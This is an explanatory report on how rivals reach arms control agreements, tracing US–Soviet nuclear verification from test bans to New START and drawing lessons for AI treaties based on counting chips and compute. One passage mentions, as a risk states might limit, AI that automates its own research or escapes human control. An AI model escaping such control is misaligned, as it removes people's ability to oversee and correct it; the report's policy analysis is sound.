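# How arms control for dangerous AI develops: from public declarations to verified treaties

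## How rivals come to limit a weapon

Arms control is cooperation between possible enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less expensive to prepare for. This follows a 1961 definition by the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, which Vaynman describes as still the most widely accepted in *Enemies in Agreement*, a book on how adversaries reach such deals. Vaynman counts about 225 formal agreements since 1713, which makes arms control only a little more common than war between states.

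In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre sort agreements by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Non-proliferation treaties, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, aim to keep the underlying technology from states that lack it. Bans allow the technology but forbid states to make or stockpile the weapon, as the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions do. Numerical limits cap how many of a weapon states may have. Rules on use govern conduct in war without restricting arsenals, like the 1907 Hague rule against bombing undefended cities.

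States also want different things from a limit. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A rival may therefore propose a limit out of fear, or because it is ahead in whatever the limit doesn't cover.

### From a declaration to a treaty

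A natural guess about how rivals arrive at a treaty has them passing through six steps.

1. A state declares a position. Its declaratory policy is what it says in public about what it will do, refrain from or not tolerate. A red line is an act that it says it will not tolerate from a rival.
2. The rival learns of the position and decides whether to believe it.
3. The two sides talk, perhaps after an accident or a crisis has alarmed them both.
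4. They adopt confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications or exchanges of data, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. One version for AI is an incident channel, a direct line through which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents.
5. They work out verification, the process of judging from monitoring and other evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement. The evidence may come from national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote systems) or from on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility that the agreement covers.
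6. They sign a treaty that limits the weapon.

On-site inspection can be extensive. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish centre for research on nuclear disarmament, reports that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

The order of the steps is only a hypothesis, and states have often skipped some of them. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships without providing for verification, and the ban on biological weapons has no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons without signing any agreement, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined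 128 treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% have no oversight of any kind, though that average combines nineteenth-century conventions with modern ones. The trend is more informative and shows that states also reverse earlier progress. They concluded seventeen new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The US–Russian treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START, which capped the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

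Researchers disagree about what moves rivals toward limiting a weapon. Wan and colleagues think verified treaties need mutual trust at a time when each side is highly vulnerable to the other. Vaynman argues for something closer to the opposite. When upheaval in a rival's domestic politics makes its enemies less sure of their low opinion of it, they risk a deal they would have dismissed a year earlier, provided it includes intrusive monitoring to make up for the lack of trust.

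The confidence-building measures in the middle of the path come in several types. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides them into actions to take and actions to avoid:

| Type | What states do | Example from another field | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Share information | Notice of planned space launches | Publishing lessons from testing AI systems |
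| Cooperation | Build contacts and skills | National contact points for cyber incidents | Regular talks between militaries on how AI might cause escalation |
| Constraint | Hold back from an activity | A limit on how often European states may hold very large exercises | A joint promise to keep AI out of certain uses |

Constraint measures are the rarest kind of measure in multilateral talks; states have mostly accepted them bilaterally or within a region. It is uncertain whether any of this leads to a treaty. The UN Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda, which Puscas quotes, describes such measures as a possible baseline for binding rules. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, they are coming back into favour because treaties have become so hard to make or keep. If so, states may adopt these measures without going on to a treaty.

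### When limits hold

Lamberth and Scharre surveyed attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to the present, and concluded that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. In deciding whether they want one, states weigh the weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and the danger of destabilising a crisis. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones, because nothing else does what nuclear weapons do. Whether states can make a limit work depends on how clearly it defines what is allowed, whether they can comply with it, whether they can check on each other, and how many countries have to agree.

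In one successful case of arms control, states agreed in 1995 not to use lasers designed to blind people permanently. The injury seemed especially cruel, and armies gave up little, since they could still use "dazzlers" that blind for a moment. The drafters also defined the weapon by its intended purpose rather than its power, so they did not have to guess how lasers would develop.

In the Second World War, by contrast, restraint on city bombing failed even though both Britain and Germany wanted it at the outset. At first their bombers attacked military targets and spared populated areas. In August 1940 German crews strayed off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and Hitler answered with the Blitz. Neither government could guarantee that its own aircrews would keep to the rule, and one navigational error was enough to end the restraint.

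Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter much less than one might expect. States broke binding treaties on poison gas in the First World War but have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which restricts exports useful for making chemical weapons. Lamberth and Scharre attribute compliance mainly to fear that the other side will respond in kind. If they are right, being able to detect and respond to violations does more to restrain states than signing a treaty.

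Their account explains past cases better than it predicts new ones, because a weapon's value and its horror may both be unknown until somebody uses it, as happened with gas and the atomic bomb. Many military uses of AI are still at that stage.

### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Lamberth and Scharre treat checking compliance as one condition among several, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider it the main obstacle. An arms race costs both sides money, so a deal in which one state refrains from arming and its rival rewards it should leave both better off. Yet such deals are rare. The standard explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a state can dispel that fear by letting its rival inspect its factories and bases.

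How much does the rival need to see? In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that admits no inspectors will keep a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the chance that the rival detects secret arming with its own spies and satellites, λ is the chance that the arming effort succeeds in a given period, and k is the cost of that effort. S is what the two sides jointly save by avoiding an arms race or a war. W is what the state expects once it has the new weapon, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the chance of detection times the reward a cheat would lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. The more decisive the weapon, and the faster a state can build it, the higher the chance of detection has to be. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum chance needed the transparency requirement.

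Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, makes the minimum harder to reach. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. But a battleship is much easier to tell from a merchant ship than a bomber factory is from an airliner factory.

When satellites and spies are not enough, the state can admit inspectors, which raises the chance of detecting cheating. But inspectors also learn where the air defences are, which stocks are low and who guards the leader. Past a certain point, this knowledge would help the rival so much that it would rather attack or out-arm the state than keep the deal. The security requirement is the most access the state can give without reaching that point. If the rival needs more access than that to be reassured, no arrangement satisfies both governments, and they go without a weapons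 limit that would benefit each of them. In the model, if inspections revealed no secrets, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Between the world wars, the great powers accepted limits on the arms they could monitor from outside and rejected limits on the rest. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so governments limited them and used espionage and newspapers to check compliance. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, whom Britain refused, partly because they would have discovered how little war material it had in stock. Because these governments did limit some arms, a general unwillingness to disarm cannot fully explain why they rejected the other limits.

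Iraq is a more contested case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003. Many scholars have explained the obstruction as a bluff to deter Iran. Drawing on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed inspectors because he feared for his life. The office in charge of hiding the programmes also ran his personal security, and Washington was trying to organise his overthrow.

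The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets can ease. Better remote sensing reduces the need for inspectors, open societies have fewer secrets to lose, and a neutral inspectorate could report only on compliance. Such an inspectorate helps only if both sides trust it not to leak secrets, and the CIA reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

### Which AI capabilities are at issue

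Discussions of arms control for AI cover several dangers, and they differ a good deal in how well they meet these conditions.

AI in nuclear command means AI in the systems that warn of an attack, advise leaders or pass on launch orders. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* takes seriously the Rome Declaration's call for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into such systems, and urges confidence-building measures in the meantime. Few states would have to agree to such a treaty, but a rival probably could not observe whether they had complied.

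Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human decision. Many countries can build them, and a "smart" missile can look just like a "dumb" one. Software also influences attacks that people order. An Iranian school was destroyed in February 2026, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues, citing a Military Times investigation, trace the destruction to outdated data in an AI targeting system that the Pentagon uses.

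General-purpose models may also help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. The dangerous knowledge is in the same model as abilities that doctors and programmers want, and once somebody publishes or steals the model, anyone can copy it.

The remaining danger is AI that automates its own research or escapes human control. A system that does the work of AI researchers could speed up the development of its successors, perhaps leading to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) includes autonomous AI that could cause human extinction among the risks that states might want an agreement to reduce. AI this capable might also have enormous military value, which, according to Lamberth and Scharre, makes states reluctant to give it up. That value also increases the fear of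 breakout, which means leaving or cheating on an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. Finke suggests that a state should give four months' notice before withdrawing from an AI agreement, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre.

### Counting chips instead of software

Unlike missiles, software takes up no physical space, and a state can copy it instead of building more. If a permitted system differs from a forbidden one only in its code, a state can install the forbidden version on a thousand machines as soon as the inspectors leave. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that outside experts can confirm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent for AI, because research into the inner workings of models does not yet produce evidence that all experts would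 accept.

Many proposals therefore focus on compute, the computing power needed to train or run AI, measured in operations or numbers of chips. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process data, often for weeks, to produce a model. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute behind leading models grew ten-billionfold between 2010 and 2022. A run on this scale needs buildings, electricity and chips from a supply chain with few producers, and it leaves traces before the model is finished. States could agree on a compute threshold, a number of operations above which they must declare a training run, allow others to monitor it, or not carry it out.

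Critics doubt that this is enough. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, objects that arms control relies on counting and capping, while AI is a general-purpose capability for which rivals compete over compute, chip factories, talent and energy. Yet all of these inputs except talent are physical. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the field, reports the researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that checks on AI could become about as manageable as nuclear checks if they focus on chips.

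Compute is still an imperfect measure of a model's abilities. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations; for one standard image-recognition test, the compute required halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer a question. Daley finds Coe and Vaynman's trade-off here as well, because the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence agencies. An inspector who checks that a training run stayed below the threshold could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which buildings are used for secret work.

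## The United States and the Soviet Union: from a missile crisis to inspected treaties

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was a single comprehensive plan. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no great power could veto punishment for cheating. Once the system was running, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed before controls began. It had no bomb, and Baruch was asking it to admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had a monopoly. The talks had stalled by the end of the year, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

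### A pause in testing, 1958 to 1961

The next serious attempt was much more limited. By the mid-1950s, fallout from open-air nuclear tests had alarmed the public in many countries. Declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive show that the US government was also considering pressure from its allies, the progress of Soviet weapons and the danger that more countries would get the bomb.

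On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did the same. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of cooperation between rivals, recounts that the pause began seven months later, after many hurried tests. It lasted almost three years, under two American presidents, without a treaty or inspectors. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva in October 1958, but were hampered by doubts about verification, pressure at home to resume testing, and each side's wish to look better than the other in public. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

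The Americans concluded that a pledge without verification could hurt them. According to the record of a meeting in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, the published diplomatic record, officials who analysed Soviet tests at first saw only moderate improvements in technology, and later something more significant. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department asked there whether to drop a similar short-term pledge, on small underground tests, from the American treaty proposal.

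### The missile crisis and the hotline

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries were close to war. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ended the crisis by exchanging letters. Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

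Kennedy had wanted UN inspectors to confirm the withdrawal on the ground, but Fidel Castro would not let them in, so the two navies improvised. Soviet crews pulled back the canvas covers on deck so that American ships and aircraft could count the missiles as they left. Coleman's *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* recounts that on 17 November the director of the CIA warned Kennedy that the United States still had a "missiles in Cuba" problem, because of several kinds of short-range Soviet missile. Kennedy had to decide how much of that risk he could accept.

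The crisis had also shown how slowly the two leaders communicated. Embassies and ministries had to encode, cable and translate each letter, which could take half a day. On 20 June 1963, eight months after the crisis, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, and it opened at the end of August. The hotline used teleprinters instead of telephones because spoken messages are easier to mishear. The leaders first made serious use of it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when each wanted the other to understand what its fleet was doing. The hotline limited no weapons, so neither side had to verify anything, which helps explain why they agreed on it so quickly.

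### Three inspections or seven

According to a Hoover Institution history, Kennedy had decided by April 1961 to keep pursuing Eisenhower's goal of a comprehensive test ban, which would cover every kind of nuclear explosion. Underground tests were the hardest to detect. Tests in the air scatter radioactive particles that drift across borders, where the other side can collect them. An underground test leaves little evidence outside the country except a tremor, and the Soviet Union had many earthquakes. Seismologists could usually identify large explosions, but small ones looked much like small earthquakes on the instruments of the time. One American proposal therefore banned underground tests only above 4.75 on the seismic scale and relied on a temporary pledge not to conduct smaller ones.

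On-site inspection was meant to resolve the doubtful cases. Inspectors would travel to the source of a suspicious tremor and look for signs of an explosion, such as radioactive debris. Soviet leaders suspected that the inspectors would also use these trips to spy.

The two sides argued for years over the number of visits. In August 1960, according to a chronology in Time, the Soviets offered three a year, while the Americans suggested twenty. The Soviets withdrew their offer in November 1961. After the missile crisis, Khrushchev raised the subject again in a letter to Kennedy dated 19 December 1962. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes the letter as giving up his absolute opposition to inspections. He would accept two or three, but the Americans were asking for seven by early 1963.

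How much difference would four more visits have made? Suppose that N tremors a year go unexplained, that k of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose q sites at random. The chance that they visit at least one test site is

P = 1 − C(N − k, q) / C(N, q)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Take seventy unexplained tremors, five of them secret tests. Three inspections have a 20% chance of reaching a test site and seven have a 42% chance. These figures are only illustrative. Real inspectors would go to the most suspicious tremors, which raises the chance, and a careful cheat would test in earthquake country, which lowers it. Still, seven is clearly better than three, and neither comes close to certainty. Whether a 42% risk would deter a cheat depends on what it stands to lose if caught, and a seismograph cannot measure that.

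The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* reports that the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov denied there was any scientific basis for the number of inspections. He then read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that allowed at most two or three automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections, by invitation. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, officials in the Kennedy administration disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they needed.

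The Harvard Crimson argued in March 1963 that each side had already conceded the main point. The United States had accepted that a few visits were enough when it asked for only seven, and the Soviet Union had accepted that a few would not expose its secrets when it offered three. The argument was reasonable, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

### Hiding a test in a cavern

American opponents of a comprehensive ban also argued that some tests might produce hardly any tremor. A bomb that explodes in tightly packed rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. In the middle of a large enough cavern, the blast spreads through the air before it reaches the walls, so much less of its energy passes into the ground. The United States confirmed this effect, called cavity decoupling, in 1966 by firing a small device inside a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal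 was around seventy times weaker than for the same explosion in packed salt.

The implications for a treaty were much less clear. A state that wanted to cheat would need the right geology, and would have to dig an enormous hole without the spoil showing up in satellite images and keep radioactive gas from leaking out. As Daley describes the argument, opponents of a ban assumed that the cheat would manage all of this, and treated any remaining chance of undetected cheating as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and how much a state would lose if it were caught.

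Daley adopts the thesis of Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who wrote a history of nuclear verification, that "adequate" verification is a political judgment. Scientists can measure the limits of instruments and the resources evasion requires, which narrows the range of reasonable opinion but doesn't settle how much of the remaining risk a country should accept. People who dislike a treaty for other reasons can exploit this by presenting each new way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. Better instruments don't necessarily end such a dispute, because opponents can raise the standard as detection improves.

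The thesis explains the quarrel over three or seven yearly inspections well, but the technical doubts were also real. With the instruments of 1963, a determined state probably could have hidden some small tests. The governments disagreed about whether those tests would matter.

### A treaty without underground tests

In the end they avoided the question. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that high-level envoys would go to Moscow, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The testing pledge was unusually useful as declaratory policy because Soviet scientists could check it themselves by sampling the air. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Khrushchev allowed the controlled Soviet press to reprint the speech.

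Khrushchev replied on 2 July. He withdrew his offer of inspections but, according to the Arms Control Association, he also stopped insisting on a comprehensive ban. He would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, because it avoided the issue of inspections. The Moscow talks opened on 15 July. Negotiators agreed on a text ten days later, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

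The speed is a little misleading. Oral histories collected by ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, show that the West had long been willing to settle for a partial ban. As early as February 1960, the United States had proposed starting with a ban on atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union had refused. The treaty became possible in 1963 because the Soviet Union had changed its mind about what it was willing to sign, not because of any new detection technology.

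The 1963 test ban didn't cover underground tests, so both countries went on testing underground until the early 1990s and developed new warheads that way. A later essay in The New York Review of Books called disarmament talks a theatre of delusion and the test ban their outstanding example. It argued that talks on the missiles themselves could and should have started in 1963. The treaty stopped most of the fallout and gave the two governments some practice in making agreements, but it didn't reduce either arsenal.

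### Counting from space

The talks on missiles began with a private letter that President Johnson sent to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on 21 January 1967. Johnson wrote about pressure in Congress to build missile defences and more missiles to get through Soviet defences. *No Losers*, Perkovich's essay on the decline of arms control, quotes his warning that each side would run up "colossal costs" without becoming much safer. Formal negotiations opened in November 1969, and in May 1972 they produced the two SALT I agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defences, and an interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. In the same week the two governments signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea.

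Moscow again refused inspectors because it feared espionage, but this time the two countries could reach a deal without them because both now had reconnaissance satellites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that national technical means, such as these satellites, were the only checks the agreements authorised. Satellites could spot missile silos, which take months to dig and do not move, and submarines large enough to carry ballistic missiles, which are visible in the shipyard.

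The agreements also protected the satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or to use deliberate concealment to defeat them. Jamming a satellite would break this promise, as would hiding a mobile missile under a net. This modest promise turned spying that Moscow had once treated as an outrage into an accepted part of keeping the peace. New START was negotiated four decades later, and its chief American negotiator recalled non-interference as one of the easiest points to settle.

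The governments relied on satellites to check compliance, so they could limit only what satellites could observe. Satellite images show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries. SALT I capped launchers, and both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, so the number of warheads rose while the agreement was in force. Some of the growth was also a concession to win approval at home. Senator Stuart Symington complained in 1972 that the administration was using the talks to "sandbag the Congress" into spending more on arms.

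### Inspectors at the bases

The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Perkovich describes the original proposal as close to a bluff. In 1981 Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded President Reagan to propose eliminating these missiles because the administration needed to look interested in arms control to get Congress to pay for new weapons. Six years later, to general surprise, Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted both the ban and inspections. The timing fits Vaynman's argument that upheaval in a rival's politics makes intrusive deals possible, since Gorbachev was then loosening control over Soviet society.

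Baker finds much the same system of checks in the INF Treaty, START I (1991) and New START (2010). Each side first gives the other a list of its missiles and launchers, and of its bombers if the treaty covers them, with their locations, and keeps the list up to date. Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites at short notice to check the list, mostly by counting items and measuring their length. Each side separately uses satellites and spies to look for missiles at places not on the list.

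When countries exchange data on their weapons, a single discrepancy can be evidence of cheating. If a country lists ten missiles at a base and inspectors find eleven, they can tell that something is wrong without knowing the size of the whole arsenal. A limited number of visits can therefore guard against cheating on a long list, provided that the host cannot predict where inspectors will go or move things before they arrive. The three treaties allowed between 10 and 28 such visits a year.

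Inspectors stayed permanently at a few missile factories. At Votkinsk and its American counterpart in Utah, their work depended on controlling every way out. The rules banned open underground passages, let monitors examine blocked ones and required notice before a helicopter or crane arrived. The monitors had their own power supply so the host could not switch off their equipment.

START I cut both countries' long-range nuclear arsenals and added rules on missile flight tests. A missile under test radios back data on its performance, and each side had to share this data and could not encrypt it, with eleven exceptions allowed a year. The treaty also let a country suspend nearly all the checks when it dispersed its nuclear forces in an emergency, because inspectors might otherwise have revealed where the missiles had gone. This provision is one answer to the problem Coe and Vaynman describe,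 in which proving compliance also exposes a state to attack.

New START capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its checks were simpler than START I's and in one respect more exact. START I assumed that every missile of a given type carried the same number of warheads, while under New START inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it. The host removed the nose cone but could keep the warheads covered, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The negotiators dropped the permanent monitoring at factory gates, which was reportedly expensive and not very useful.

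Verification did not become more thorough with every treaty. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification provisions of its own and officially applied for only one day. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by Baker, called it "domestic political theater". American intelligence agencies thought they could not confidently verify Russia's compliance after START I expired, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because keeping the extra weapons would cost too much.

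### Twenty years of shared experiments

While diplomats negotiated limits on missiles, scientists kept working on a problem the negotiators of 1963 had failed to solve, which was how to reliably detect underground nuclear tests. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries. The group designed a worldwide system for pooling seismic data and tried it out in international experiments, the first large one in 1984. No comprehensive test ban existed at the time, and for long stretches nobody was negotiating one.

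When governments finally negotiated a test ban in the mid-1990s, they had a tested design to work from. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Its monitoring network, planned at about 300 stations, records waves from explosions through the ground, the sea and the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. Analysts locate a test by comparing when the waves reach different stations, or by running wind models backwards from where the particles were found. The network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

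The treaty's verification works, but the treaty has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Daley treats the Group as evidence that rivals can test methods together before they agree on limits, but warns that its work took two decades and could rely on existing arms control institutions.

### Violations and withdrawals

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outwards, because one deep inland could help to guide a nationwide missile defence. Moscow said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. It admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

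In 2014, 26 years after the INF Treaty entered into force, Washington accused Russia of secretly testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation and went on to deploy the missile. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended in 2019. Perkovich suggests that Moscow may have come to see the ban as unfair after the military balance in Europe shifted against Russia.

The United States detected both violations, so the quality of monitoring cannot explain why the Soviet Union dismantled its radar but Russia kept its missile. A better explanation is how much Moscow stood to gain from cooperating with Washington. In 1989 Gorbachev wanted further agreements, and the United States had said it would not conclude START while the radar stood. By 2014, after annexing Crimea, Russia had little cooperation left to lose.

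The United States has also damaged the system, usually openly. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to leave them. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, even though Russia was complying with it, to build defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. The treaty allowed withdrawal, so inspections could not have prevented it.

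The overall record is still fairly good. Baker finds no widely accepted case in which either country tried to keep a strategic arsenal far above a ratified, verified limit. Under the three treaties with extensive inspections, the only accusation of serious secret cheating concerns the INF missile. Baker adds that the systems are untested in one sense, because the absence of large-scale cheating might mean either that inspection deterred it or that neither country much wanted to try.

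### After New START

Russia suspended its part in New START's data exchanges and inspections in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and no agreement has replaced it. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the main limits for another year. President Trump at first called this a good idea, but the United States never formally answered, and on the day the treaty expired Trump called for a new and "modernized" treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister then said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This is a conditional, unilateral declaration, much like the one the Soviet Union made to begin the testing pause in 1958.

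American critics of New START argued that its caps kept the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026). The treaty also left out shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. The Trump administration wants an agreement that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and deals with China's growing arsenal. China says the two larger nuclear powers must cut their arsenals first.

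By late September the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The same three countries, with Britain and France, had gone further in January 2022, when they named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

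Two days after the summit, Lewis (2026) proposed in *The 700 Club* that the United States, Russia and China immediately pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers each. When Washington and Moscow last exchanged totals, in September 2022, the United States had 659 and Russia had 540. Lewis puts China at about 492, or 642 if every one of its new silos holds a missile, so none of the three would have to dismantle anything. Warheads would be much harder to limit, because the United States has more than 3,700, Russia about 4,600 and China just over 600.

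Satellites alone could check the pledge, although they cannot tell a loaded silo from an empty one. The pledge would put the three countries roughly where the superpowers were in 1972, with a cap on launchers, no inspectors and no limit on warheads. Lewis presents it only as a way to gain time for talks.

### Baker's lessons for AI

Baker studies this history to find out whether states could verify an agreement on AI, focusing on rules on training models with large numbers of specialised chips. Governments and companies would probably raise objections about secrecy, cost and the lack of any precedent. For each objection, Baker asks whether nuclear negotiators overcame a problem as bad or worse. They did on secrecy, since the superpowers told each other where their nuclear missiles were based, which is surely more sensitive than the address of a data centre.

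Baker's optimism about checks on chips depends on preparation. Engineers need to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them, and governments need to start with a limited system that they can extend later. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of the long-range missiles on which their survival depended.

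But weak early systems can fail badly. Baker's main example comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them. Its original inspections covered declared facilities, and in the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq had nearly built a bomb using secret ones. Governments then wrote a stronger agreement that lets inspectors follow up suspicions almost anywhere in a country. They had time to do so because Iraq had not finished its bomb. Governments might not have time to fix an AI agreement if a violator could train a dangerous model and copy it before anyone noticed.

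Baker also concedes that states may be less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, because they do not yet see AI as a comparable threat to their security. That willingness may have grown since the study appeared in 2023. The study's central comparison still depends on chip inspection methods that were unfinished when Baker wrote.

### How long it took, and under what conditions

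| Agreement | Formal talks opened | Signed | What it limited | On-site inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | October 1958 | August 1963 | Tests in the air, under water and in space | None |
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | None |
| INF | November 1981 | December 1987 | All intermediate-range ground-launched missiles | 20 a year at first, later 10 |
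| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | Up to 28 a year |
| New START | Spring 2009 | April 2010 | Deployed long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | Up to 18 a year |

The United States and the Soviet Union moved quickly on steps that needed no verification. They agreed on the hotline eight months after the crisis that prompted it, and on the test ban eight weeks after Kennedy's speech, once they stopped trying to agree on inspections. Inspection took far longer, and the first American inspectors reached Soviet missile bases in 1988, forty-two years after Baruch's proposal. New START took about a year, but its negotiators inherited most of their methods and had worked with the same counterparts for decades. If the two countries lose that experience, the next treaty will probably take longer.

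Being able to count the weapons helped a great deal. Missiles, silos, submarines and bombers are large, few and hard to mistake for anything civilian. The superpowers limited launchers when they could check compliance only by satellite, and limited warheads only after agreeing to on-site inspections.

Rough parity also mattered, though not for every agreement. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union would not accept a freeze that kept it behind. China refuses to join talks today for the same reason. By the end of the 1960s the Soviets had nearly caught up in long-range missiles, so both governments could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority. The United States was well ahead when the 1963 test ban was signed, but that treaty did not limit the size of anyone's arsenal, so the weaker side could sign it and keep building.

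Daley doubts that AI has an equivalent of nuclear parity. Each superpower could destroy the other whatever the exact number of weapons, so a small lead mattered little and was easy to give up. If a lead in AI might turn into a lasting monopoly, the leading country has much less reason to halt development and accept inspection.

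## The ban on biological weapons: a treaty without inspection

Biological weapons use germs or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban them completely within two and a half years of an American declaration, and neither insisted on inspecting the other. By contrast, they argued about inspectors for decades before they cut their nuclear arsenals.

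On 25 November 1969, President Nixon declared that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. It would destroy its stocks, which included about 100 kilograms of dried anthrax spores, and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. Three months later Nixon extended the pledge to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

### Nixon's motives and Moscow's suspicions

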